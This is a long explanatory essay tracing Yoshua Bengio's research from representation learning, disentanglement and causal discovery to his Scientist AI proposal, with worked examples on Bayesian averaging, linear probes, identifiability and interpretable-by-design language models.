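# Yoshua Bengio's path from representation learning to AI safety through explicit explanatory hypotheses

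## Hypotheses, posteriors and two ways to make a model understandable

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has proposed an AI system that would state its beliefs about the world as readable hypotheses, each with a probability. Would such a system be safer than current ones? If so, would that be because its hypotheses are readable, or because of some other part of the design?

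Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind current AI. CBS News, in an interview headlined *We're racing towards huge dangers*, calls him the most cited scientist alive. He spent most of his career working to make machines more intelligent, but ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his priorities in 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he describes cutting his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, and concluding that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director, now develops his proposal under the name Scientist AI.

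Bengio intends the core of Scientist AI to be a predictor, not an agent. A predictor estimates how likely something is and has no stake in the answer. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast compared it to a weather model when he interviewed Bengio. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes an agent as a system that tries to change the world to achieve its goals. Whether a model is a predictor or an agent has little to do with how readable it is, since an agent could write out its hypotheses in plain English and a predictor could compute its probabilities in a form that nobody can follow.

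### Networks, hidden causes and interventions

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the examples. Phones use a neural network to find photos of dogs, though no engineer wrote a rule for what a dog looks like. The network turns a photo's pixels into lists of numbers that describe the photo, called its representation, and uses them to produce the word "dog". Two pictures of the same dog, taken at noon and at dusk, differ in nearly every pixel but should have similar representations.

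A latent variable is something that people do not observe but infer because it helps explain what they do observe. For example, when a patient's thermometer shows 39 °C, the infection causing the fever is latent. In Bengio's recent work, the latent variables are sentences that are either true or false. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these are the ones people care about, because the interesting questions are those not already answered in the data.

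A causal model describes which variables directly cause which others, and how. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write it as one equation per variable, giving that variable's value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Suppose it rains on 30% of nights, a lawn sprinkler runs on 20% of nights regardless of the weather, and the grass is wet in the morning if either happened. The equation for the grass is "wet = rain or sprinkler". The grass is dry only when both causes are absent, which happens on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of nights, so it is wet on the other 44%. If the grass is wet, the chance that it rained is therefore 0.30 ÷ 0.44, or about 68%.

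An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If a neighbour hoses the lawn every night, the grass is always wet, but the chance that it rained stays at 30%. The 68% can be calculated from a record of how often rain and wet grass occur together, but choosing between the two numbers requires the causal model, which specifies that rain wets the grass and not the reverse. This matters for safety because predicting what harm an action would cause means predicting the effect of an intervention, and a system that has learned only which things tend to occur together can get this wrong.

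An explanatory hypothesis is a statement or causal model proposed to explain data, with a probability attached. "It rained last night", with its probability of 68%, is a small example.

### Weighing hypotheses with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to obtain such probabilities. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before the data. The rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. The result is the posterior.

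Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and both possibilities start out equally likely. It comes up heads three times in a row.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of three heads | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.20 |
| 80% heads | 0.5 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2560 | 0.80 |

One could now use only the more probable hypothesis, which puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 80%. Keeping both hypotheses and weighting each by its posterior gives 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.8, or about 74%. The relative difference is small here, but it can be much larger for rare events. If three tails in a row would cause an accident, the chance of one in the next three tosses is 0.2³ = 0.8% under the biased-coin hypothesis alone. Averaging over both hypotheses gives 3.1%, nearly four times as much, and about four fifths of that comes from the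 fair-coin hypothesis, which the first method leaves out.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, base much of their case for Bayesian methods on this point. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, a cautious system should report the averaged probability of harm. Ordinary training doesn't favor this averaging, because a network that puts all its weight on one explanation scores just as well. Whatever protection averaging gives against overconfidence would remain even if the hypotheses were strings of numbers that nobody could read.

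The averaging also covers only the hypotheses on the list. If the coin example had a third possibility, a coin with heads on both sides, and all three were equally likely at the start, the same three tosses would give the two-headed coin a posterior of 61%. The 80% coin would drop to 31% and the fair coin to 8%. The first calculation had no arithmetic errors, but it gave the two-headed coin no weight because that coin wasn't on the list.

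Priors also matter, and in practice they are rarely equal. Bengio and colleagues would set them by simplicity, so that a theory's prior roughly halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. They concede that the choice of language for writing theories is important and unsettled.

The sum takes seconds with two or three hypotheses, but nobody can compute it for most real questions. The 2025 paper uses wet grass to show why. Inferring wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass means summing over every other possible cause (snow, sleet, sprinklers) and every relevant fact that the question leaves out. Twenty unstated yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and three hundred have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. These counts assume that the causal structure is known. If it isn't, even ten variables allow about four billion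 billion ways to draw the causal arrows between them without forming a loop.

Bengio proposes the usual remedy, amortized inference, which trains a neural network once to answer many such questions quickly instead of computing each sum from scratch. The answers are approximate, and the network that produces them could be opaque even if the hypotheses are short and clear. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although strong play takes a large neural network. They accept this opacity and expect that the precise answer to a particular question will generally stay uninterpretable, though a user could ask for more and more detailed explanations of it.

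### Examining a trained network, or designing a readable one

People who want to understand a neural network can examine it after training or design it so that its intermediate steps are readable from the start.

Most research has examined networks after training. Researchers first looked for single neurons that matched single concepts, such as a neuron for cats, and did not find them, as Astral Codex Ten recounts in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. They then looked for patterns across many neurons. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as the past tense, from a network's representation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that even if a probe is perfectly accurate, the network may ignore the feature it detects. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder,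 rewrites a representation as a short list of active features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that training it twice from different random starting points gives different features. Their team, Guide Labs, builds networks designed to be understandable and so has an interest in this argument, but it is well documented that networks can contain information they don't use.

Researchers can narrow that gap by changing a network's internal parts and observing the effect on its output. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that such experiments give more trustworthy local explanations, but that these are hard to combine into an account of the whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026),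 in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months.

In October 2026, however, the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of the units it examined have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important update but says it does not show that interpretability will soon be solved. If the estimate holds up, the case for designing readable networks from scratch is somewhat weaker, because ordinary networks would be easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed.

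Gao and colleagues count a network as readable by design if its readable parts are causally necessary, meaning that they lie on the path of the computation and changing them directly changes the output. The simplest example is the concept bottleneck model. To identify a bird from a photo, it first computes readable concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If a person sees that the model got the beak shape wrong, they can correct it, and the prediction will update. The weakness is that the model loses any information not covered by its list of concepts. Later designs carry this information through a side channel, which recovers accuracy but lets part of the computation bypass the readable concepts.

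Guide Labs has built a language model of this type with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. An automated pipeline labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and a concept layer sits just before the output. The score of each candidate word is an exact sum:

score of a word = contributions of the individual concepts + an unexplained remainder

If the concept "cooking" adds 2.0 to the score of "oven", deleting that contribution lowers the score by 2.0. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and a penalty for interpretability that stayed fixed as the models grew. This is good evidence against the old assumption that readable models must be weak. But the sum shows only how far "cooking" moved the output. The large network underneath, which identified the text as being about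 cooking, is not readable, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that it is.

Bengio's proposal also belongs with the designed systems, but its readable pieces are claims about the world, such as "the oven was left on", rather than labels for things inside the network, such as "cooking". A claim can have a probability and serve as the cause of something else, and evidence can count against it.

### Readable, faithful and true

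An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and true if it matches the world. People often assume that a readable explanation is faithful, or that a faithful one is true, and they do so most easily when the explanation is well written.

Suppose a system with a moisture sensor in the lawn puts the chance that it rained last night at 90% and explains this by saying "the grass is wet". Anyone can understand that explanation. If the grass is wet but the system got its 90% from the calendar, because it is November, the explanation is true but unfaithful. An intervention reveals this, because changing the sensor's reading to "dry" leaves the answer at 90%. If the system did rely on the sensor, but the sensor is broken and the grass is dry, the explanation is faithful but false. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would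 also be faithful, but too hard to understand to be useful.

Madsen and colleagues turn the sensor test into a definition. An explanation implies how much the output should change if part of the input or the computation changes. To be faithful, the explanation must predict the observed change within a set tolerance, and training must have prepared the network for the altered state. Without that preparation, the output may only show how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also raise a problem for any system explained in words. An internal variable labelled "sports" may carry hidden information about gender as well as sports. The explanation would then give the variable's numerical contribution exactly but still mislead a reader who trusted the label.

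Establishing whether a system's answer is true requires evidence from outside the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call their predictor honest when its probabilities depend on its prior, its data and the kind of model it is, and not on the effects its answers would have. They write that honesty in this sense "allows for fallibility" because the predictor may have too little data, a bad prior or too little computing power. Someone who never considered a two-headed coin could honestly report 80% for the biased coin and still be wrong about which coin it is.

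## 2009–2019: Learned representations and the hope of separating their factors

In 2012, people who built machine learning systems still spent much of their effort choosing features by hand. A programmer who wanted to detect cars might first write code to find edges and circles, then train a classifier on the results. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) reviewed methods that let a network learn its features from data instead. That year a deep network cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes of photos, from 26.1% to 15.3%.

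Much of the review is about what makes one representation better than another. Bengio and his co-authors wanted representations to be distributed, meaning that several features together describe each input and each feature helps to describe many inputs. A program that sorts animal photos into separate clusters needs a thousand clusters to distinguish a thousand kinds of photo, whereas ten yes-or-no features, such as "has fur" and "is in water", have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The features also take fewer examples to learn, since every photo of a furry animal helps to train the fur feature, whatever else is in the picture. Bengio had argued this at greater length in a 2009 book, *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*.

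The case for depth, or stacking many layers, is similar. Later layers can reuse what earlier layers have computed, so one wheel detector can help recognize cars, bicycles and trains. For some families of functions, a shallow network needs exponentially more units than a deep one. Higher layers can also be more abstract, so a feature that stands for "car" should stay the same when the car moves or the lighting changes.

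Bengio and colleagues also wanted a representation to disentangle the factors of variation, the separate causes that make one input differ from another. A photo depends on the light and on the objects' shapes and materials, and a shadow across a table can look like the edge of an object. In a disentangled representation, one part would track the light and another the shapes, so moving a lamp would change only the part for light. They preferred to separate as many factors as possible and throw away as little information as possible, because researchers rarely know in advance which tasks will come up. Dropping the lighting would be simpler and might work for recognising tables, but a later task might need it.

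Bengio and his coauthors wanted representations that generalize and "make it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers or other predictors". As evidence, they cite two 2011 competitions on transferring knowledge between tasks, both won by representation learning methods. They argue for disentangling on the grounds of robustness and reuse across tasks, and never argue that a person should be able to read the factors.

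Bengio and colleagues suggest that people have names for categories because the world really does fall into such clusters, which brains discover and cultures pass on. If that is right, a network that found the real structure of its data would end up with concepts that people already have words for, and its representations would be readable without extra work. Bengio and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but any hope that a network will find readable variables by itself depends on something like it.

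However, when an input has too many possible explanations for the posterior to be written out in full, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to compute a compact code that is still enough to answer any question about the factors. This code would be just as useful for prediction even if people couldn't read it.

They left open how to train a model to separate the factors. They listed assumptions that might help, such as that only a few factors change from one moment to the next and that only a few matter for any one example. They expected the model to learn the separation from vast numbers of unlabelled examples.

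### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to measure what each layer of a network has learned. They ran images through a network, recorded the numbers at one layer, and trained a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the right label from those numbers alone. The probe is linear, so it scores each label by a weighted sum of the numbers. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same object.

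In ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 76% after the seventh of sixteen blocks of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although training directly pushes only the final layer to be readable in this way.

This is consistent with the fact that a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it, because a probe measures how easy the information is to extract, not how much there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photo of a lion beside a printout of computer code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time to run only from the photo.

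A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. One of Alain and Bengio's own measurements illustrates this. They probed a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training it, when its connections were still random. The random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The untrained network's own answers were no better than guesses, so it can hardly have been using the information the probe found.

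Probes can also reveal a part of a network that does nothing. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep for its task, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the half that the shortcut bypassed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out, however, that a probe may fail because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple to extract it.

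*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model relies on a feature. They used a probe to find where the feature lies in the representation, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Probing and intervening can give different results. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), researchers used probes to find spatial information in two models. In Chameleon-7B, changing the representation along a single direction had the expected effect. In one part of the other model, BAGEL, no intervention had an effect specific to spatial questions, even when the researchers removed sixteen directions at once. They concluded that the spatial information there was mixed with the model's general abilities.

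### Why unlabelled data cannot pick out the factors

By 2018 most attempts at disentangling used variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from it. A variational autoencoder also pushes the numbers towards a simple random distribution in which each is independent of the others. Researchers strengthened that push in various ways, hoping that making the numbers independent would make them correspond to the real factors.

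Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough. Take pictures of grey discs that differ only in size and brightness. Suppose that the two vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread, and measure both as distances from their average. A network could describe each disc by its size and its brightness, or it could use these two numbers:

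first number = (size + brightness) ÷ √2

second number = (brightness − size) ÷ √2

The two new numbers hold the same information as size and brightness, with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, so a network can rebuild every picture from them perfectly. Plotted by size and brightness, the discs form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The new numbers therefore also follow independent bell curves with the same spread. But they are completely entangled, because if a disc's size goes up by 1, the first number rises by 0.71 and the second falls by 0.71. The pictures provide no basis for choosing "size" over "size plus brightness".

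The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with smoothly spread values. Infinitely many alternative descriptions mix every factor into every number, yet have the same distribution as the true factors and produce the same data. To construct one, Locatello and colleagues stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the results, and undo the stretching. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish these descriptions, so it isn't guaranteed to find the true one, however many examples it has.

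Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentangling. Real data may have structure that rules out the wrong descriptions, and a method can be built to exploit that structure. They argue that disentangling depends on assumptions about this structure, which must be true of the data. The 2012 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent had already listed assumptions of this kind, so the result damages it less than it may seem to. But the result undercuts the hope of separating the factors mostly by learning from vast amounts of unlabelled data.

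Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough in practice. They used six methods, each at six strengths, on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew, and repeated every combination from 50 random starting points.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models disentangled. The method and its strength setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A lucky run often beat an unlucky one that had a better setting, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels for the true factors. When they chose a setting for its results on one set of images and tested it on another with a different measure of success, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 54.9% of the time, compared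 with about 50% for guessing.

Locatello and colleagues also tested one of the benefits promised in the 2012 review. If disentangled features generalize better, a classifier that uses them should need fewer examples. When they compared classifiers trained on 100 examples with classifiers trained on 10,000, they found no reliable advantage for the more disentangled models. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence against the idea, because few of their models were well disentangled. They asked future researchers to demonstrate concrete benefits of disentanglement and named interpretability as a promising candidate.

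### How interventions can identify the factors

Factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions together allow only one answer, apart from trivial differences such as the order and scale of the numbers. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) states that without identifiability, even infinite data and computing power can't guarantee that a representation reflects the truth.

Extra information can make it possible to recover the original factors. Suppose a network is trained on pairs of discs that differ in brightness but not in size. Only one number changes within a pair if the network represents size and brightness separately, while both change if it uses the rotated numbers, which each mix the two. Training that favors fewer changes will therefore lead to the first representation. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and other researchers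 used pairs like this, which share some factors but not all. The supervision is weak because the method doesn't require labels for which factors a pair shares, but somebody or something has to produce the pairs.

Bengio worked on a version that uses interventions. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, which he co-wrote with Ahuja, Mahajan and others (2022), assumes that someone can hold one factor constant while the others vary. For the discs, this could mean printing a batch in one shade of grey but many sizes.

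Their proof has two steps. The first narrows the possible descriptions down to weighted sums of the true factors. It requires that the pixels depend on the factors through a polynomial, and that the network rebuild the image with a polynomial of the same degree. Take a single factor z and pixels that depend on z and z². If the network's own number contained z², then its square would contain z⁴, which appears nowhere in the pixels. So the network's number can only be a multiple of z plus a constant. With several factors, each of the network's numbers is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

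network's number = a × size + e × brightness + b

In the second step, the researchers use the batch with a single shade of grey and require one of the network's numbers to stay the same across it. The discs in this batch vary in size but not in brightness, so the number can stay the same only if a is zero, which rules out "size plus brightness". The number then equals brightness, up to a shift and a change of scale.

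One such intervention on each factor identifies all of them. The network doesn't need information about which factor was fixed or at what value. The factors may depend on each other in any way, as long as their values still fill out a region in every direction and the other factors keep varying freely during an intervention. This is an advantage over the earlier methods, which had to assume independent factors. But different factor values must never produce the same picture, and the polynomial condition is strict.

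On artificial data that met these conditions, Ahuja and colleagues scored how closely the network's numbers matched the true factors, with 100 as a perfect match. Scores were between 60 and 80 before the second step and between 95 and 100 after it. They then tried images of two balls, where the polynomial condition does not hold and the theory guarantees only an approximate answer. Scores were between 33 and 43 with one intervention per factor and between 77 and 88 with five. Using up to nine improved them little on average.

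Interventions can separate the factors, though images require several interventions per factor. That may be practical for a robot that can move its own arm, or in genetics, where laboratories can switch off one gene at a time. It is much harder to see how anyone would intervene this way on a person's intentions or the causes of a war, and a general predictor would need latent variables like these.

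### Repeatable representations and true ones

Work since 2025 has clarified what a network learns from data alone. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that researchers had often treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the network gives nearly the same representation, and structurally identifiable if it matches the real factors behind the data. They prove that, under mild conditions on the network, many common kinds of network learn statistically identifiable representations, up to a rotation and a small error. Matching the real factors requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

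A representation could therefore be repeatable and still be wrong. But if two runs give different features, at least one of them has missed the true ones. This is a problem for sparse autoencoders, whose features change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, with the same data and different random starting points. In one case, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a list of the features it "truly" uses.

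*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that fail to reappear from one run to the next together cover the same region of the representation each time. It is as if each run recovered the same plane of size and brightness, but with the axes at a different angle.

Nelson and colleagues show that a classical method, independent component analysis, can often determine the angle. It finds the axes along which the numbers are most independent, and it works only if the data are not bell-shaped, since a round cloud has no preferred axes. With this step added, a plain autoencoder separated the factors in artificial test images about as well as the best specialized methods. In a large model of cell microscope images, the same step separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, and the model then generalized better to new data. These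 results are some of the best evidence so far for what Bengio, Courville and Vincent had hoped for in 2012.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that the factors are identifiable without labels or interventions if each affects the data in its own direction and every combination of factor values can occur. The discs fit this description fairly well. Changing a disc's size alters the pixels at its rim, changing its brightness alters the pixels inside, and discs of any size can have any shade. A change in "size plus brightness" would alter both sets of pixels.

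But many real quantities can't occur in every combination. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of a resistor in a circuit. An engineer would describe it by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely.

Joshi and colleagues use the example in a wider criticism of how the field measures success. Most papers report a single score on artificial data, and they found that every common score fails in some ordinary situation. One stayed perfect when nine out of ten factors were missing. Another, of the kind Ahuja and colleagues used, could reach 0.97 out of 1 for an entangled representation if the true factors were strongly correlated. Correlation probably doesn't explain Ahuja and colleagues' gains on polynomial data, which were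 just as large when the factors were independent, but it is a reason to distrust high scores reported without such a comparison.

The resistor example also shows a problem that better scores would not solve. A network could describe the circuit by temperature and current alone without losing information, because the other two quantities follow from them, but a network with a separate feature for voltage would be equally correct. Joshi and colleagues write that the right level of description depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the representation alone. Engineers keep all four quantities because they measure them, buy parts by them and talk about them, but the sensor readings contain none of these reasons. Even a perfect fit to the data therefore does not by itself produce variables that a person would recognise. The preference for those variables has to come from outside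 the data, and Bengio later looked for it in human language.

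## 2017–2022: From hidden features to causal statements in words

Data alone may not lead a network to describe a disc by its size and brightness rather than by sums and differences of the two. But people have a word for "size" and none for "size plus brightness", and Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposed using this as a clue to which description to learn. The prior in the title is the learner's starting assumption about what kind of variables are worth finding.

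A sentence about a few named concepts can make a strong prediction. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, give the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". Similar rules for pixels, such as one that predicts a pixel from three others, are very hard to find. If short, reliable statements are possible only with the right variables, a learner that looks for such statements might find the variables that people talk about.

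### A few concepts at a time

Bengio took the mechanism from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work unconsciously, and attention selects a few items and makes them available to all the brain's other processes. Bengio leaves subjective experience aside and counts mental content as conscious if people can report it in language.

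In the proposed system, an encoder network turns observations into a large set of features. An attention mechanism picks out a handful of them, partly at random and partly based on memory and its previous choices. These features make up a "thought", such as that a pile of blocks will fall off the table. That is fairly easy to predict, unlike exactly where each block will land. Another network can turn the thought into a sentence, and a verifier network later compares the stored thought with what happened.

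In a 2019 revision, Bengio gave the assumption a mathematical form, the sparse factor graph. A factor graph writes the probability of a full set of values as a product:

probability = (factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor m) ÷ Z

Each factor depends on only some of the variables and is large for combinations of values that go together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The graph is sparse if every factor involves few variables, as a sentence involves few words. A full probability table for ten yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 independent entries, but if nine factors linking two variables each are enough, they need only 9 × 4 = 36 numbers.

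The variables in such a graph still depend on one another. "Fork" and "knife", for example, often occur together. Bengio therefore drops the autoencoder methods' requirement that the variables be independent.

Bengio expects a fairly simple mapping between thoughts and sentences, but one that loses information, because a thought can include imagery that is hard to put into words. This mapping could let a human teacher's sentences steer the encoder towards concepts that have a word or short phrase, without anyone labelling its features. His only claim about explanations is that the approach would make it "easier for a trained agent to communicate verbally its high-level state". The agent's sentence would cover only the few selected features, not the encoder's computation, and Bengio describes no test of whether a sentence matches the thought behind it.

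He also had no complete method for training the attention mechanism. If it were rewarded only for accurate predictions, it would select pairs of features where one trivially predicts the other, producing statements that are true but useless. He suggested rewarding variety and, ultimately, using the reward that the agent earns by acting on its thoughts.

*The Consciousness Prior* is a research proposal and reports no experiments. Bengio recommends starting with toy problems without language input, so that any success would be due to the training method alone. *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019) extended the idea to reasoning over graphs, where a thought consists of a few nodes and the links between them.

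### Learning which variable is the cause

A short, reliable statement can still mislead readers about causes. "When umbrellas are open, it is usually raining" is true, but opening an umbrella doesn't bring rain. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) use this example in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* to motivate a method for learning the direction of causation from changes in the data.

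Suppose it rains on 20% of days in the dry season, and a commuter opens an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A causal model stores the chance of rain and the chance of an open umbrella in each kind of weather, while a reversed model stores the chance of an open umbrella and the chance of rain when the umbrella is open and when it is closed. Both fit the dry season perfectly. In the rainy season it rains on 60% of days, but the commuter's habits stay the same.

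| Model | Stored probability | Dry season | Rainy season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Rain | 20% | 60% |
| Causal | Umbrella open, if it rains | 90% | 90% |
| Causal | Umbrella open, if it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
| Reversed | Umbrella open | 26% | 58% |
| Reversed | Rain, if the umbrella is open | 69% | 93% |
| Reversed | Rain, if it is closed | 3% | 14% |

The causal model has one number to relearn and the reversed model has three. If each variable has N possible values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1, or 9 and 99 for ten values.

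Training works by gradient descent, which shifts each number in the direction that makes the latest observation more probable. The causal model puts the chance of an open umbrella in the rain at 90%. Each open umbrella on a rainy day pushes this number up with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and each closed one pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. In either season, open umbrellas are nine times as common as closed ones on rainy days, so the average push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The reversed model puts the chance of rain at 69% when the umbrella is open, but the true figure in the rainy season is 93%, so the average push is 0.24 upwards. Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is zero for any mechanism that has not changed, provided that the model has the right causes for it and learned it correctly.

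To test this, they generated artificial data with two variables of ten values each. They drew 100 starting distributions and changed the distribution of the cause in 100 ways for each, for a total of 10,000 runs. The causal model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the reversed model caught up. A small sample after a change is therefore more useful than a large one for finding the direction of causation, which is unusual in machine learning.

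The researchers then used the speed of adaptation as a training signal. The learner starts with a 50% probability that A causes B. After each change, it compares how probable the two models made the new data while they were adapting, and updates its probability by gradient descent. The gradient has a simple form:

gradient = current probability − posterior probability given the new data

Each step therefore moves the learner towards the Bayesian posterior. If the learner starts at 50% and the new data are three times as probable under the causal model as under the reversed one, the posterior is 75%, and the learner moves towards that. The learner's probability for the correct direction approached 100% within 500 changes, whether the variables could take 10 values or 100.

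In a last experiment, the researchers hid cause and effect from the learner by mixing them with a 45-degree rotation, the same operation that makes "size" and "size plus brightness" indistinguishable in the disc example. The learner had to find the rotation that undid the mixing, and training on changes in the data led it to a correct angle. Finding causes in real images is a much larger problem, because the encoder in this experiment had only one adjustable number, its angle. Bengio and colleagues call it the simplest possible encoder.

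### Where the speed test fails

The learner in these experiments did not know what had changed, but the researchers always changed the cause. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, also studied changes to the effect. They found that the argument from counting parameters was unsound, because the standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move rather than how many there are. When the cause changes, the squared distance that the reversed model's parameters have to move is at least N times that of the causal model's. When the effect changes, either model can be closer.

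For example, suppose that in the dry season the commuter starts opening the umbrella at random on 26% of days, whatever the weather. The causal model's 90% and 10% must both change to 26%. In the reversed model, the 26% for open umbrellas stays the same, but the 69% and 3% for rain must both change to 20%. Le Priol and colleagues measure such changes in log-odds. On that scale, the squared distances add up to 11.8 for the causal model and 9.7 for the reversed one, so the wrong model needs less adjustment.

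In one set of simulations by Le Priol and colleagues, with 20 values per variable, the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of changes to cause and effect. When they generated the distributions in another way, the causal model adapted only slightly faster, even after changes to the cause. They conclude that the original hypothesis, that the true causal model always adapts fastest, is false. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) found the same limit in models for studying fairness.

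Larger problems also need a better way to represent uncertainty. For more than two variables, the 2019 method stores a separate probability for each possible arrow. Suppose the evidence shows that either A causes B or B causes A, and both are equally likely. Giving each arrow a separate 50% probability implies a 25% chance that both exist and a 25% chance that neither does. Bengio's later work avoids this by sampling whole causal graphs.

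### Independent mechanisms and sparse changes

The umbrella example assumes the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which Schölkopf, Locatello, Bengio and colleagues state in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). Under this principle, each variable arises from its causes through a separate mechanism. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about another.

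Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the countries, but temperature falls with altitude in much the same way in both. A model that stores the altitudes separately from their effect on temperature can reuse what it learned about that effect in the other country. A model that predicts altitude from temperature would have to relearn everything.

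From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. They trace the underlying ideas to economists such as Trygve Haavelmo and Herbert Simon, so this part of Bengio's programme originated outside deep learning.

A pandemic looks like a counterexample, since it changes how people work, travel and shop all at once. A possible answer from Goyal and Bengio is that when people can't explain a change in a few existing words, they invent a new word, which adds a variable that makes the change simple to describe. "Lockdown" is arguably such a word. This account of language is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because one can nearly always add a variable after the fact.

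Schölkopf and colleagues describe finding the variables as a central open problem. Most work on causality assumes that somebody has already chosen them. The two-variable experiments mostly avoided the problem because researchers had set up A and B in advance.

### Fast intuition and slow reasoning

Goyal and Bengio connect these ideas through the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and easy to put into words. A driver on a familiar road relies on System 1 and can chat with a passenger, but has to stop talking and use System 2 when construction blocks the way. Goyal and Bengio argue that neural networks were already good at System 1 tasks and needed extra assumptions for System 2.

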